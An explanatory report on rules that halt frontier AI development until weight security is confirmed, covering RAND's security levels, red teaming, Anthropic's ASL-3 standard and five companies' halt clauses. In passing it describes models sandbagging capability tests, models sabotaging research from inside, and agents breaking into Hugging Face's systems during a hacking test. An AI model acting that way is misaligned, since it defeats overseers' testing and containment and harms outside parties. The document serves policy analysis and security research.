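# Rules that halt frontier AI development until security is confirmed

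## What a halt-and-resume rule is

A halt-and-resume rule requires an AI developer to stop work on its frontier models when it cannot show that it can protect them from theft, and allows it to resume once it can show this. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, usually in a safety framework (a published policy that links stated levels of dangerous ability to the safeguards each level requires), or a government can impose one.

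Under a halt-and-resume rule, a developer must halt training and deployment of its most capable models if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability and nobody confirms within a set period, such as four weeks, that the developer's security is good enough for such a model. The developer may resume only once it has that confirmation. No company appears to have published the rule in this form, but its parts are older and come mostly from proposals and pledges made in 2023 and 2024.

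### The rule in operation

The rule has five parts. The trigger is the event that starts the confirmation window. The window is the time the developer has to get confirmation, here four weeks. Confirmation is a finding by a named party, based on stated evidence, that the required security is in place. The halt is a stop to specified work if the window ends without that finding. The resume condition is what the developer must show before the work restarts.

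Lowfield, an invented company, has a policy that requires a certain standard of security for any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. On 1 March its testers report that a new model can do this. Their report is the trigger, and Lowfield has until 29 March. It need not stop anything yet, but as interim measures it cuts the number of staff who can reach the model's files and postpones the public launch. Meanwhile an outside security firm, which the policy names as the confirming party, starts attacking Lowfield's systems with the company's permission. On 24 March the firm finds that a single engineer could copy the model out of the research cluster without anyone else's approval. Lowfield's staff begin a repair that they expect to take three weeks.

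On 29 March the firm still cannot sign, so the halt begins. Lowfield suspends training of its next model and shuts off its own staff's access to the new model. The repair is ready on 17 April. The firm repeats its attack, which fails, and signs on 22 April. This satisfies the resume condition, so training restarts that day, 24 days after it stopped.

Lowfield would have had to halt on 29 March even if the firm had found no flaw and had simply run out of time. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, because even a company with excellent defences must stop if its security has not been confirmed by the deadline. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued for placing the burden there in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper that *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out,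 so developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development, and to require security that could hold off state-level hackers, until adequate protections exist.

### Why theft matters so much

The files that Lowfield has to guard hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, describes what a thief would gain by stealing such files. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for training. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's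 architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor what customers ask for, but they cannot monitor a stolen copy. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the first policies of this kind, pointed out in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that anyone with access to the weights may also be able to undo the refusal training. He cited experiments in which researchers did so cheaply with Meta's Llama 2 models. A developer cannot undo a theft, either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

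A rule about security has to apply earlier in a model's life than a rule about misuse, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, even if the model is only partly trained. Restrictions on what customers may ask have no effect until there are customers. Development begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, when the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The company then uses the model internally, often before releasing it to the public. Public release usually lets customers send requests to the model while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

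METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made this distinction using biological weapons as the example. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If a model could raise the risk from such weapons, METR wrote, the developer needs strong information security before it is safe to *build* the model, and monitoring and usage restrictions before it is safe to *deploy* it. A developer without that security should protect its existing weights as well as it can, and build no more models with such abilities until its security is sufficient.

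A halt does little to protect weights that already exist. Lowfield's new model was on much the same servers on 30 March as on 28 March, and the flaw the security firm had found was still unfixed. The halt did stop the company from creating a stronger model that would be more worth stealing, and it closed some routes to the existing one because fewer people and programs were using it. Karnofsky went further than most company policies do, arguing that a developer that cannot protect a dangerous model should not even store it.

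### Five levels of security

"Good enough" needs a scale, and the usual one comes from the same RAND study. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each takes its definition from the attacker that a system can *likely* stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who spray untargeted attacks at everyone.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for an easy opening, who put moderate effort into any one target.
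- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind they can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions in the world.

The May 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write requirements for the top level of the scale. It describes attackers at that level as having state-level infrastructure and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

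The security level a rule requires can decide whether a halt happens. Lowfield's flaw was that one engineer acting alone could steal the model. Lowfield would therefore have failed a policy that required SL3, which covers insiders. SL2 does not cover them, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. If Lowfield had promised only SL2, it might have received its signature on time and continued development.

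The scale also measures only the protection of weights, so a developer could fully comply with a rule about weights and still lose its training methods to a rival. A rival who learns those methods may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this kind of knowledge, which is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

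### Where the idea comes from

Conditional halts entered company policy on September 19, 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the central promise as one to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever the company's ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic also meant the pause as an incentive, arguing that people who wanted bigger models would have a reason to solve the safety problem because solving it would allow further scaling.

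A week later METR, which had been consulting with several parties on such policies, described the general concept. A responsible scaling policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling "until protective measures improve". The quoted phrase is an early form of a resume condition. METR asked for clear limits, matching protections, evaluations that would catch warning signs, readiness to pause if protections fell behind, and a way to hold the developer accountable. It did not propose a deadline for the protections to catch up.

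Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme, the companies would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), already contains much of the later rule. Crossing a threshold is the trigger, and the refusal to develop or deploy is the halt. The companies could continue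 only if they assessed the remaining risk as below the threshold, which amounts to a resume condition that each company judges for itself. The commitments contain no confirmation window.

Such rules came to be called "if-then commitments". Bengio and Hinton's paper uses the term, and Karnofsky, who credited it to another paper, explained it most fully. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. His example concerns a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. If a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist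 group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. By 2026 such commitments had become common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them a key part of companies' frameworks.

### Moratoriums, late launches and waiting periods

People use "pause" for several different arrangements. A general moratorium would stop every developer at once, regardless of what its models could do or how well it secured them. A halt-and-resume rule stops only a developer whose security is inadequate for a particular model, and lets competitors with adequate protections continue. METR saw political value in this conditional form because people could agree to it whether they thought catastrophe was near and expected a halt soon, or thought the danger was remote and expected no halt at all. But METR did not present it as better than a moratorium. In October 2023 it revised its page after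 readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if one could be reliably achieved. METR's staff held differing views on the question.

Delaying a release is a much smaller step than halting development. The launch date moves, but training continues, staff go on using the model, and the weights are as exposed as before. Anthropic's 2023 promise allowed for a pause in scaling "and/or" a delayed launch, so outsiders could not tell from it which to expect. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve company policies. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, and six contain both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment alone, so training could have continued during a halt under their policies.

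A fixed waiting period ends on a set date. If a law made developers wait thirty days between notifying a regulator and releasing a model, they could release it on day 31 whether or not anybody had looked at it. Under a halt-and-resume rule, the halt starts on a set date, after the four weeks have run, but ends only when evidence confirms that security is adequate. The halt might last a day or it might last years, and METR thought a policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely for abilities that call for protections far beyond present ones.

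### What a deadline adds

Suppose Lowfield has an if-then commitment with no deadline. Its testers report the dangerous ability on 1 March, and the security review begins. In April the reviewers ask for more access, and in June they also have to examine a new data centre. Throughout the review, Lowfield can truthfully say that nobody has found its safeguards inadequate, and it can keep training without breaking its commitment. The commitment covers what Lowfield must do if its security is adequate or inadequate, but not what it must do while the review is unfinished. A deadline fills this gap by treating security as inadequate if it has not been confirmed within the four weeks.

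One could object that a well-written if-then commitment leaves no gap between the trigger and the halt. Read strictly, Karnofsky's example forbids a developer to deploy or store the model until the mitigations exist, so the halt should begin on the day of the trigger. A four-week window is weaker, because it lets the developer keep a dangerous model for up to 28 days under security that nobody has confirmed.

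The objection is right about the wording, since a four-week limit is looser than the rule Karnofsky wrote down, but the limit would considerably tighten promises like those of Google DeepMind and the Seoul signatories. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, said that if a model reached its warning thresholds before the mitigations were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols". It set no date for either. The Seoul signatories promised to stop if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds, but a company that is still trying to do so has not yet established that it cannot.

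## What it takes to confirm a security level

Lowfield's halt ended when a security firm repeated an attack and the attack failed. This result is good evidence that a single engineer can no longer copy the model, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency could not. Whether the firm's signature should count as confirmation therefore depends on the security level that Lowfield's policy requires.

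### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

RAND interviewed more than 30 people from government, the security industry and AI companies to draw up its levels. For each level, it listed the minimum measures a system would need to meet that level's goal. The lists are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs everything on the SL3 list. RAND offered them as rough guidance, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a reviewer who ticks every item has not yet shown that the system would stop the attackers that level is meant to stop.

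At SL3 the developer mainly removes ways of reaching the weights. It keeps them in central storage on dedicated machines, and staff work with the model through software that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, the control Lowfield lacked. RAND puts criminal gangs and disgruntled employees at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Controls on insiders also help against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop can do whatever that employee can. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, so an attacker who gets past one still faces another.

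Intelligence agencies have access to many zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. At SL4 the developer therefore does not rely on software alone at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage. Confidential computing, a set of processor features, shields the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model is running. The company bans personal devices near the equipment, vets its investors, and hires security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies. RAND asks for four independent layers at this level and expects them to reduce convenience and productivity much more than SL3 does. In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing feasible in the near term but not ready for production use.

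At SL5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The model weights are kept in an enclave, a group of machines at a single site, inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, which rules out interactive coding. Transfers too large for the enclave's narrow outgoing link must go on encrypted disks. Shielding blocks stray radio signals that could leak data, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. RAND's own SL5 list calls for eight independent layers of security.

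Developers would have to change how they train models to adopt these measures. Training across several sites might become infeasible because the sites could no longer exchange large amounts of data over a network. Some of the necessary hardware is also missing. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, memory isolation depends on the host computer's processor, but the standard calls for the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It leaves most ordinary controls to other documents and later versions, so nobody could yet confirm SL5 by checking its requirements alone.

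Reviewers may also disagree about what a level demands. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Two competent and honest reviewers could therefore examine the same data centre and reach opposite conclusions about SL4.

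### How long each level takes to build

Few build times have been published. The closest published figure for SL3 comes from Anthropic, whose AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard covers many of the same attackers. Anthropic published a list of the controls it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 and put the standard into effect seven months later, in May 2025, as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A company starting from SL2 would probably need longer, because Anthropic already had many of the controls in place when it published the list, and ASL-3 leaves out some insiders whom SL3 covers.

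RAND warned that some measures for the higher levels may take years. It advised a developer that needs to climb several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures early and start on them while finishing the easier ones. RAND judged that SL5 was impossible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, wrote that if American security came to depend on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do it.

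The SL5 Standard is meant to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that they could reach it within six months of deciding to. That timeline assumes the developer has already built the facilities, influenced the design of the chips and set up a way to vet its staff, none of which it can do at short notice. A developer that hasn't made these preparations when its testers report a dangerous ability will not reach SL5 in four weeks, which is only enough time to check security that is mostly in place already.

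Nevo suggested a partial remedy for developers that realise only after training how important a model is and how much protection it needs. The US Department of Defense or Department of Energy would build small, highly secure data centres to host such models. These centres could run models but not pretrain them.

### Installed, working, and free of intruders

When a company says its security is good enough, it may mean that it has installed the right controls, that those controls stop attackers, or that no attacker is already inside. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a company called Lowfield requires a second person's approval for every copy of its model's weights, but an old automated account can still make copies without it. The control is installed but doesn't work. If Lowfield then closes that gap, the control will stop everyone else, but an intruder who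 already used the gap to set up a hidden account can still copy the weights.

An audit is the natural way to check whether the controls are installed. Auditors read the company's configuration files, inspect a sample of machines, ask staff how they do their work, and look for exceptions to the rules. They need to cover every copy of the weights because, as RAND points out, a thief can take a less protected copy however well the company guards the main one. Exceptions are common even in serious programmes. After putting ASL-3 security into effect, Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

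A red team, a group of testers who attack the system with the company's permission, checks whether the controls work. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and source code, and permission to act as a malicious employee. At SL4, RAND also asks for repeated attempts, some automated and some manual, to get the weights out.

Investigators carry out a compromise assessment to find out whether an intruder is already inside. They search the logs for unusual activity and compare running machines with a "gold image", a reference copy of how each machine should be configured. They can also check honeypots, decoys such as fake weight files that no honest employee has a reason to open. RAND asks for frequent assessments at SL3 and continuous ones at SL4 on every device with access.

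A clean result means only that the investigators found no trace of an intrusion. Logs go back only as far as the company has kept them, and an intruder with enough control may be able to alter them, which helps explain why RAND wants hardware to protect them at SL4. Investigators may also not know what to look for. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, for months before its public disclosure in 2014. Even if no intruder is in the network now, one may have copied the weights earlier and left.

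### What a failed attack proves

A red team that breaks in shows that the security is inadequate, while a failed attempt is evidence against a weakness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one.

A reviewer learns little from a failed break-in if the testers are much weaker than the attacker. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Lowfield can withstand a criminal gang. If it cannot, a good commercial team would break in 80 per cent of the time. If the team tries and fails, the chance that Lowfield can withstand the gang rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 per cent. Now suppose the reviewer also puts the chance of withstanding a leading intelligence agency at 50 per cent. If Lowfield cannot withstand the agency, the same team might still break in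 only 10 per cent of the time, because it could not use most of the openings available to the agency. Its failure then raises the chance only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53 per cent.

Hired testers are weaker than a state in several ways. They have weeks to work, while a state may have years. They also know of fewer flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL over nine years, and concluded that defenders should expect a capable attacker to hold several unreported ones at any time. Hired testers can send a fake email to see who clicks on it, but they cannot legally blackmail an engineer or bribe a supplier, and RAND includes extortion and bribery among the methods that developers must defend against. Nevo argues that commercial testing cannot reproduce the techniques of state-sponsored operations.

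A reviewer can partly make up for testers being less capable than real attackers by giving them a head start. If the testers have no zero-day, the company can give them the access one would provide and see whether the next layer stops them. This fits RAND's advice that from SL3 upwards a defender must assume attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Such a test gives good evidence about each layer by itself, but less about an attacker who can defeat several in one operation.

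Some evidence depends much less on the attacker's skill. RAND put the storage that frontier models need in the terabytes. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. If hardware limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, and the defenders have that long to notice it. A reviewer can inspect this limit directly without estimating the attacker's skill.

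The calculation holds only if the limit covers every way data can leave, including on disks that people could carry out of the building. Such a narrow link also makes it hard to run a business. RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected eventually to lower them enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult.

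### Who could confirm

The developer knows its own systems best and has full access to them. It can judge within days whether they meet a security level, because its security staff watch them all the time. Although the developer also has the most to lose from a halt, the SL5 Standard leaves it an important decision. The standard adapts US government rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence, and has the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building.

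The developer usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may examine, although the auditor has a reputation to protect and can compare the developer with other clients. When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect, it held several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, both of which required audits. These are general standards for managing information security, and a certificate does not establish that a particular kind of attacker would fail to steal a model's weights. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since February 2026, provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the policy, the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that Anthropic had done everything it promised without assessing whether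 its weights were safe.

A developer can give up some of its control over the choice of reviewer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Those reports cover the risks of its models in general, but the same arrangement would suit a security review, because executives who wanted to avoid a halt could not pick a lenient firm on their own.

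An outside firm that first sees a company's systems on the day of the trigger will spend much of a four-week window learning how they work. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for a long period, would already know the systems and would notice things a visiting auditor might miss, such as a control that engineers switch off whenever a deadline is close. The evaluator's independence would depend on who pays them, who can remove them, and whether they can report a problem without the company's approval. An evaluator who can reach the weights is one more insider who could steal them, so it would be safer to let evaluators see configurations, logs and test results but only watch as staff handle the weights.

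Of the possible testers, only a government agency can attack as a state would. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion and the credentials of real employees. Developers would then have to fix critical findings quickly. An agency does not depend on the developer's fees, but a government that wants its national champion to stay ahead may be reluctant to find a reason to halt it. An agency might also save its strongest tools for foreign targets, since RAND notes that each use of a valuable zero-day risks exposing it. With quarterly exercises, a developer might wait up to three months to be tested unless the agency kept a team ready.

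A capable outside firm with enough time and access could reasonably confirm SL3. Without a government's help, confirmation of SL4 or above would have to rest mainly on the system's design, such as its independent layers and its limits on outgoing data, because no test available to the company would closely resemble the attack it fears.

### What companies disclose

People outside a company can rarely check any of this. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies, including one to protect the weights of unreleased models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these promises. The average score was 17 per cent for weight security and 53 per cent for all eight commitments together. Eleven companies, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero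 for weight security.

The 17 per cent measures what the companies had published about their security, not how secure they were. The researchers asked whether each company had cybersecurity practices for its model weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point for each question only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence for a yes. The 16 companies could earn 48 points in total, and an average of 17 per cent works out at about eight, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

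Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with excellent security would have scored zero if it had never written about it. The companies had not promised to publish such details, and some may have kept quiet to avoid helping attackers. Others largely do not develop models, so a promise about weights hardly applied to them. The low score is better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept their promise than that their security was poor. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies publish what they have done, for example six months after signing. A halt-and-resume rule needs the same precision because, without it, a developer and its reviewer will be arguing about what counts as proof during the confirmation window.

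### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 is an example of a developer confirming its own security. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the safeguards also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

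The security measures were among more than 100 new controls. Employees who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expired automatically. Company devices would run only approved software. Staff in security and related roles made up 5.2 per cent of the workforce, near the bottom of the standard's expected range of 5 to 10 per cent.

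Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. It also said that red teams had simulated attacks, and that it used central logs, automatic alerts and honeypots to look for intruders. It disclosed a good deal about these methods but little about what the testers had managed to do. Anthropic judged the evidence sufficient but said it was not claiming "total assurance".

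The changelog attached to Anthropic's policy shows that the company changed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the new safeguards. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An employee without such access is a "basic" insider, however skilled. After the change, the standard still required Anthropic to protect the weights from basic insiders, but no longer from sophisticated ones, who are the employees best placed to steal them.

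Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. They pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access, and that the group might include much of the technical staff. They also suspected that the company had breached its own policy before the change, though they accepted that it might have complied through temporary measures that were too costly to keep up.

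Anthropic argued in the changelog that the dangers ASL-3 addresses did not justify protection against these insiders. It said the weapons danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. They were more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and the few employees capable of stealing the model added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic said the main danger from these models was that they would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require theft.

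The critics replied that a thief might want the model for commercial reasons and that it could then spread widely. They added that a stolen model able to speed up AI research would be dangerous in the hands of a less careful developer. Their strongest point was that criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own engineers may not be secure against criminals, and the standard still promised protection against criminals. RAND's analysis supports this point, since it treats controls on insiders as a defence against attackers who pose as insiders. However, narrowing the promise did not remove the controls, and every employee who wanted access to the weights still needed a second person's approval.

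Anthropic's reasons could justify a narrower standard, but they do not explain why the company adopted it eight days before the announcement. No public evidence shows whether its security would have met the earlier version. In late May 2025, an honest reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic met ASL-3 and still refused to confirm that the same servers met RAND's SL3, because SL3 requires protection against the insiders whom Anthropic had excluded from its standard.

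A halt-and-resume rule could prevent such a change during the window by fixing the text of the required standard on the day of the trigger. That text would need to name the attackers and employees it covers. This matters more under Anthropic's current policy, which no longer lists specific controls for future levels of AI capability. The company found such lists too rigid and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers it should address. Without a list of controls to check, a reviewer has to judge whether the argument succeeds, which depends on which attackers the developer has agreed to include.

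## What triggers a halt

Lowfield's four weeks began on 1 March because its testers reported that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Most published policies depend on such a finding. A rule could also take effect when the testers cannot tell whether the model has the ability, when someone finds a weakness in the company's security, or when a review ends without settling whether the security is adequate. Any of these events can start a confirmation window or the halt itself. The choice of triggers largely determines how often a developer has to stop and whether the developer or its critics must produce the evidence.

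### Triggers based on what the model can do

A model crosses a capability threshold when tests show that it has the dangerous ability described in the policy. This trigger is the easiest to defend because it rests on positive evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence fits the description. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If testers tried a model on ten such systems and it broke into three, they would have to decide whether three is "many", and anyone who disagreed could object that the testers had chosen which ten systems to try.

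A model's test result can also change later. OpenAI's definition covers a "tool-augmented" model, meaning one connected to software that it can operate. A model that fails a test in March may pass it in June because an engineer has written better tools for it, even though its weights are the same. A developer that tests each model only once, shortly before release, would miss this change.

A more precise definition may give a later warning. OpenAI defines two ways a model can reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement. The first is fairly precise. The model must cause a generational improvement, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A company could measure this, but only months after the danger began. The second, being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier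 warning, but it is much easier to dispute which models qualify.

Testers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. A perfect score shows only that the test was too easy. The answers may have been in the model's training data. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing worse in tests than it would in real use. If testers cannot find a method that overcomes sandbagging, OpenAI's framework directs them to use "a conservative upper bound" of the results.

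Suppose Lowfield's policy sets a threshold of 70 correct answers out of 100 on a test about pathogens. The new model declines to answer 40 of the questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its true score could be anywhere from 45, if it knew none of the 40 answers, to 85, if it knew them all and withheld them. Lowfield would have to stop under a rule triggered by a possible crossing of the threshold, but could carry on under a rule that requires a demonstrated one.

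A rule that halts development whenever a model might have crossed a threshold would, taken literally, almost never let a developer work. Bengio and Hinton's group argued that tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability, so a careful tester could rarely clear a capable model. The rule therefore has to state how likely a crossing must be to trigger a halt, for instance a probability above 5 per cent in the judgement of a named panel.

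### Triggers based on security

Security fails when a red team, an audit or an actual theft shows that the defences would not stop the attackers named in the policy. A thorough red team will usually find some flaw, so the rule has to separate flaws that could expose the model weights from those that could not. Security has failed if one engineer can copy the model without anyone else's help, but probably not if the only flaw is an unpatched marketing laptop with no route to the research cluster.

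A July 2026 failure at OpenAI is harder to classify. During a test of their hacking ability, some of its agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI responded by immediately pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet.

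A rule written only to prevent theft might not have required that pause. RAND's levels describe how well a company protects its weights from theft, but this incident was a failure to contain the company's models. Yet an opening that lets an agent reach the internet might also let someone send weights out, so a reviewer who had confirmed the company's security before the incident would have good reason to reassess it. A rule should state in advance whether such a breakout triggers a halt.

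Security is unconfirmed when the window closes and the reviewer has neither found a serious flaw nor gathered enough evidence to sign. The review may have started late, or two competent reviewers may disagree about what SL4 requires, as RAND's experts did. Suppose Lowfield's reviewer discovers that a software fault erased ten days of access logs in February. Nothing suggests an intrusion on those days, but the company can no longer rule one out. A rule that halts work only after a security failure would let Lowfield continue, while a rule that requires confirmation would halt it, perhaps for a long time, because the logs can't be recovered and the reviewer will need other evidence.

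Halting development whenever security is unconfirmed reverses the burden of proof. A review that reaches no finding is then enough to stop the work, whereas under a rule triggered only by a failure, the work would continue until someone showed a flaw. Medicines regulators similarly keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, even if nobody has evidence of harm.

### What five companies promised

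Companies' published policies mainly use the model's capabilities as the trigger for a halt. METR's comparison quotes passages from twelve of these policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the same twelve companies on their commitments. xAI (2025) published a revised framework at the end of December. The table compares the halt clauses in the 2025 versions of five developers' policies.

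| Company and version | What triggers the halt | Does it cover training? | What leaves discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches a Critical threshold and OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level | Yes: "halt further development" | Company leaders may reject the advice of the internal safety group |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A model needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic has in place | Yes, for more capable models | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
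| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" before the mitigations are ready | Yes, by METR's count | Mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Meta, 2025 | A model reaches the critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated" | Yes: "we will stop development" | The model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| xAI, December 2025 | Letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe | No | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" the system |

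OpenAI's clause is narrow, although it sounds the firmest. The company promises to halt "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it can specify a safeguard by writing it down. The halt could therefore end on the day the company finished the document, although elsewhere the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The blog ailabwatch, which follows AI companies' safety policies, similarly complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards commit OpenAI to little because they generally don't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

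Four of the five companies judge how dangerous a model is, or what safeguards it needs, partly by what their competitors have done. Under Meta's wording, a model triggers the halt only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so Meta may continue if a rival has already released a model that can do the same. Google DeepMind compares its models with those already "widely available". Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the risk. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in OpenAI's framework, which lets the company judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparing them with competitors' practices.

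The researchers report a concern that such clauses let standards fall across the industry, since each company that relaxes its safeguards lowers the baseline for the rest. They also report an argument for the clauses from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a fixed threshold puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead without similar safeguards.

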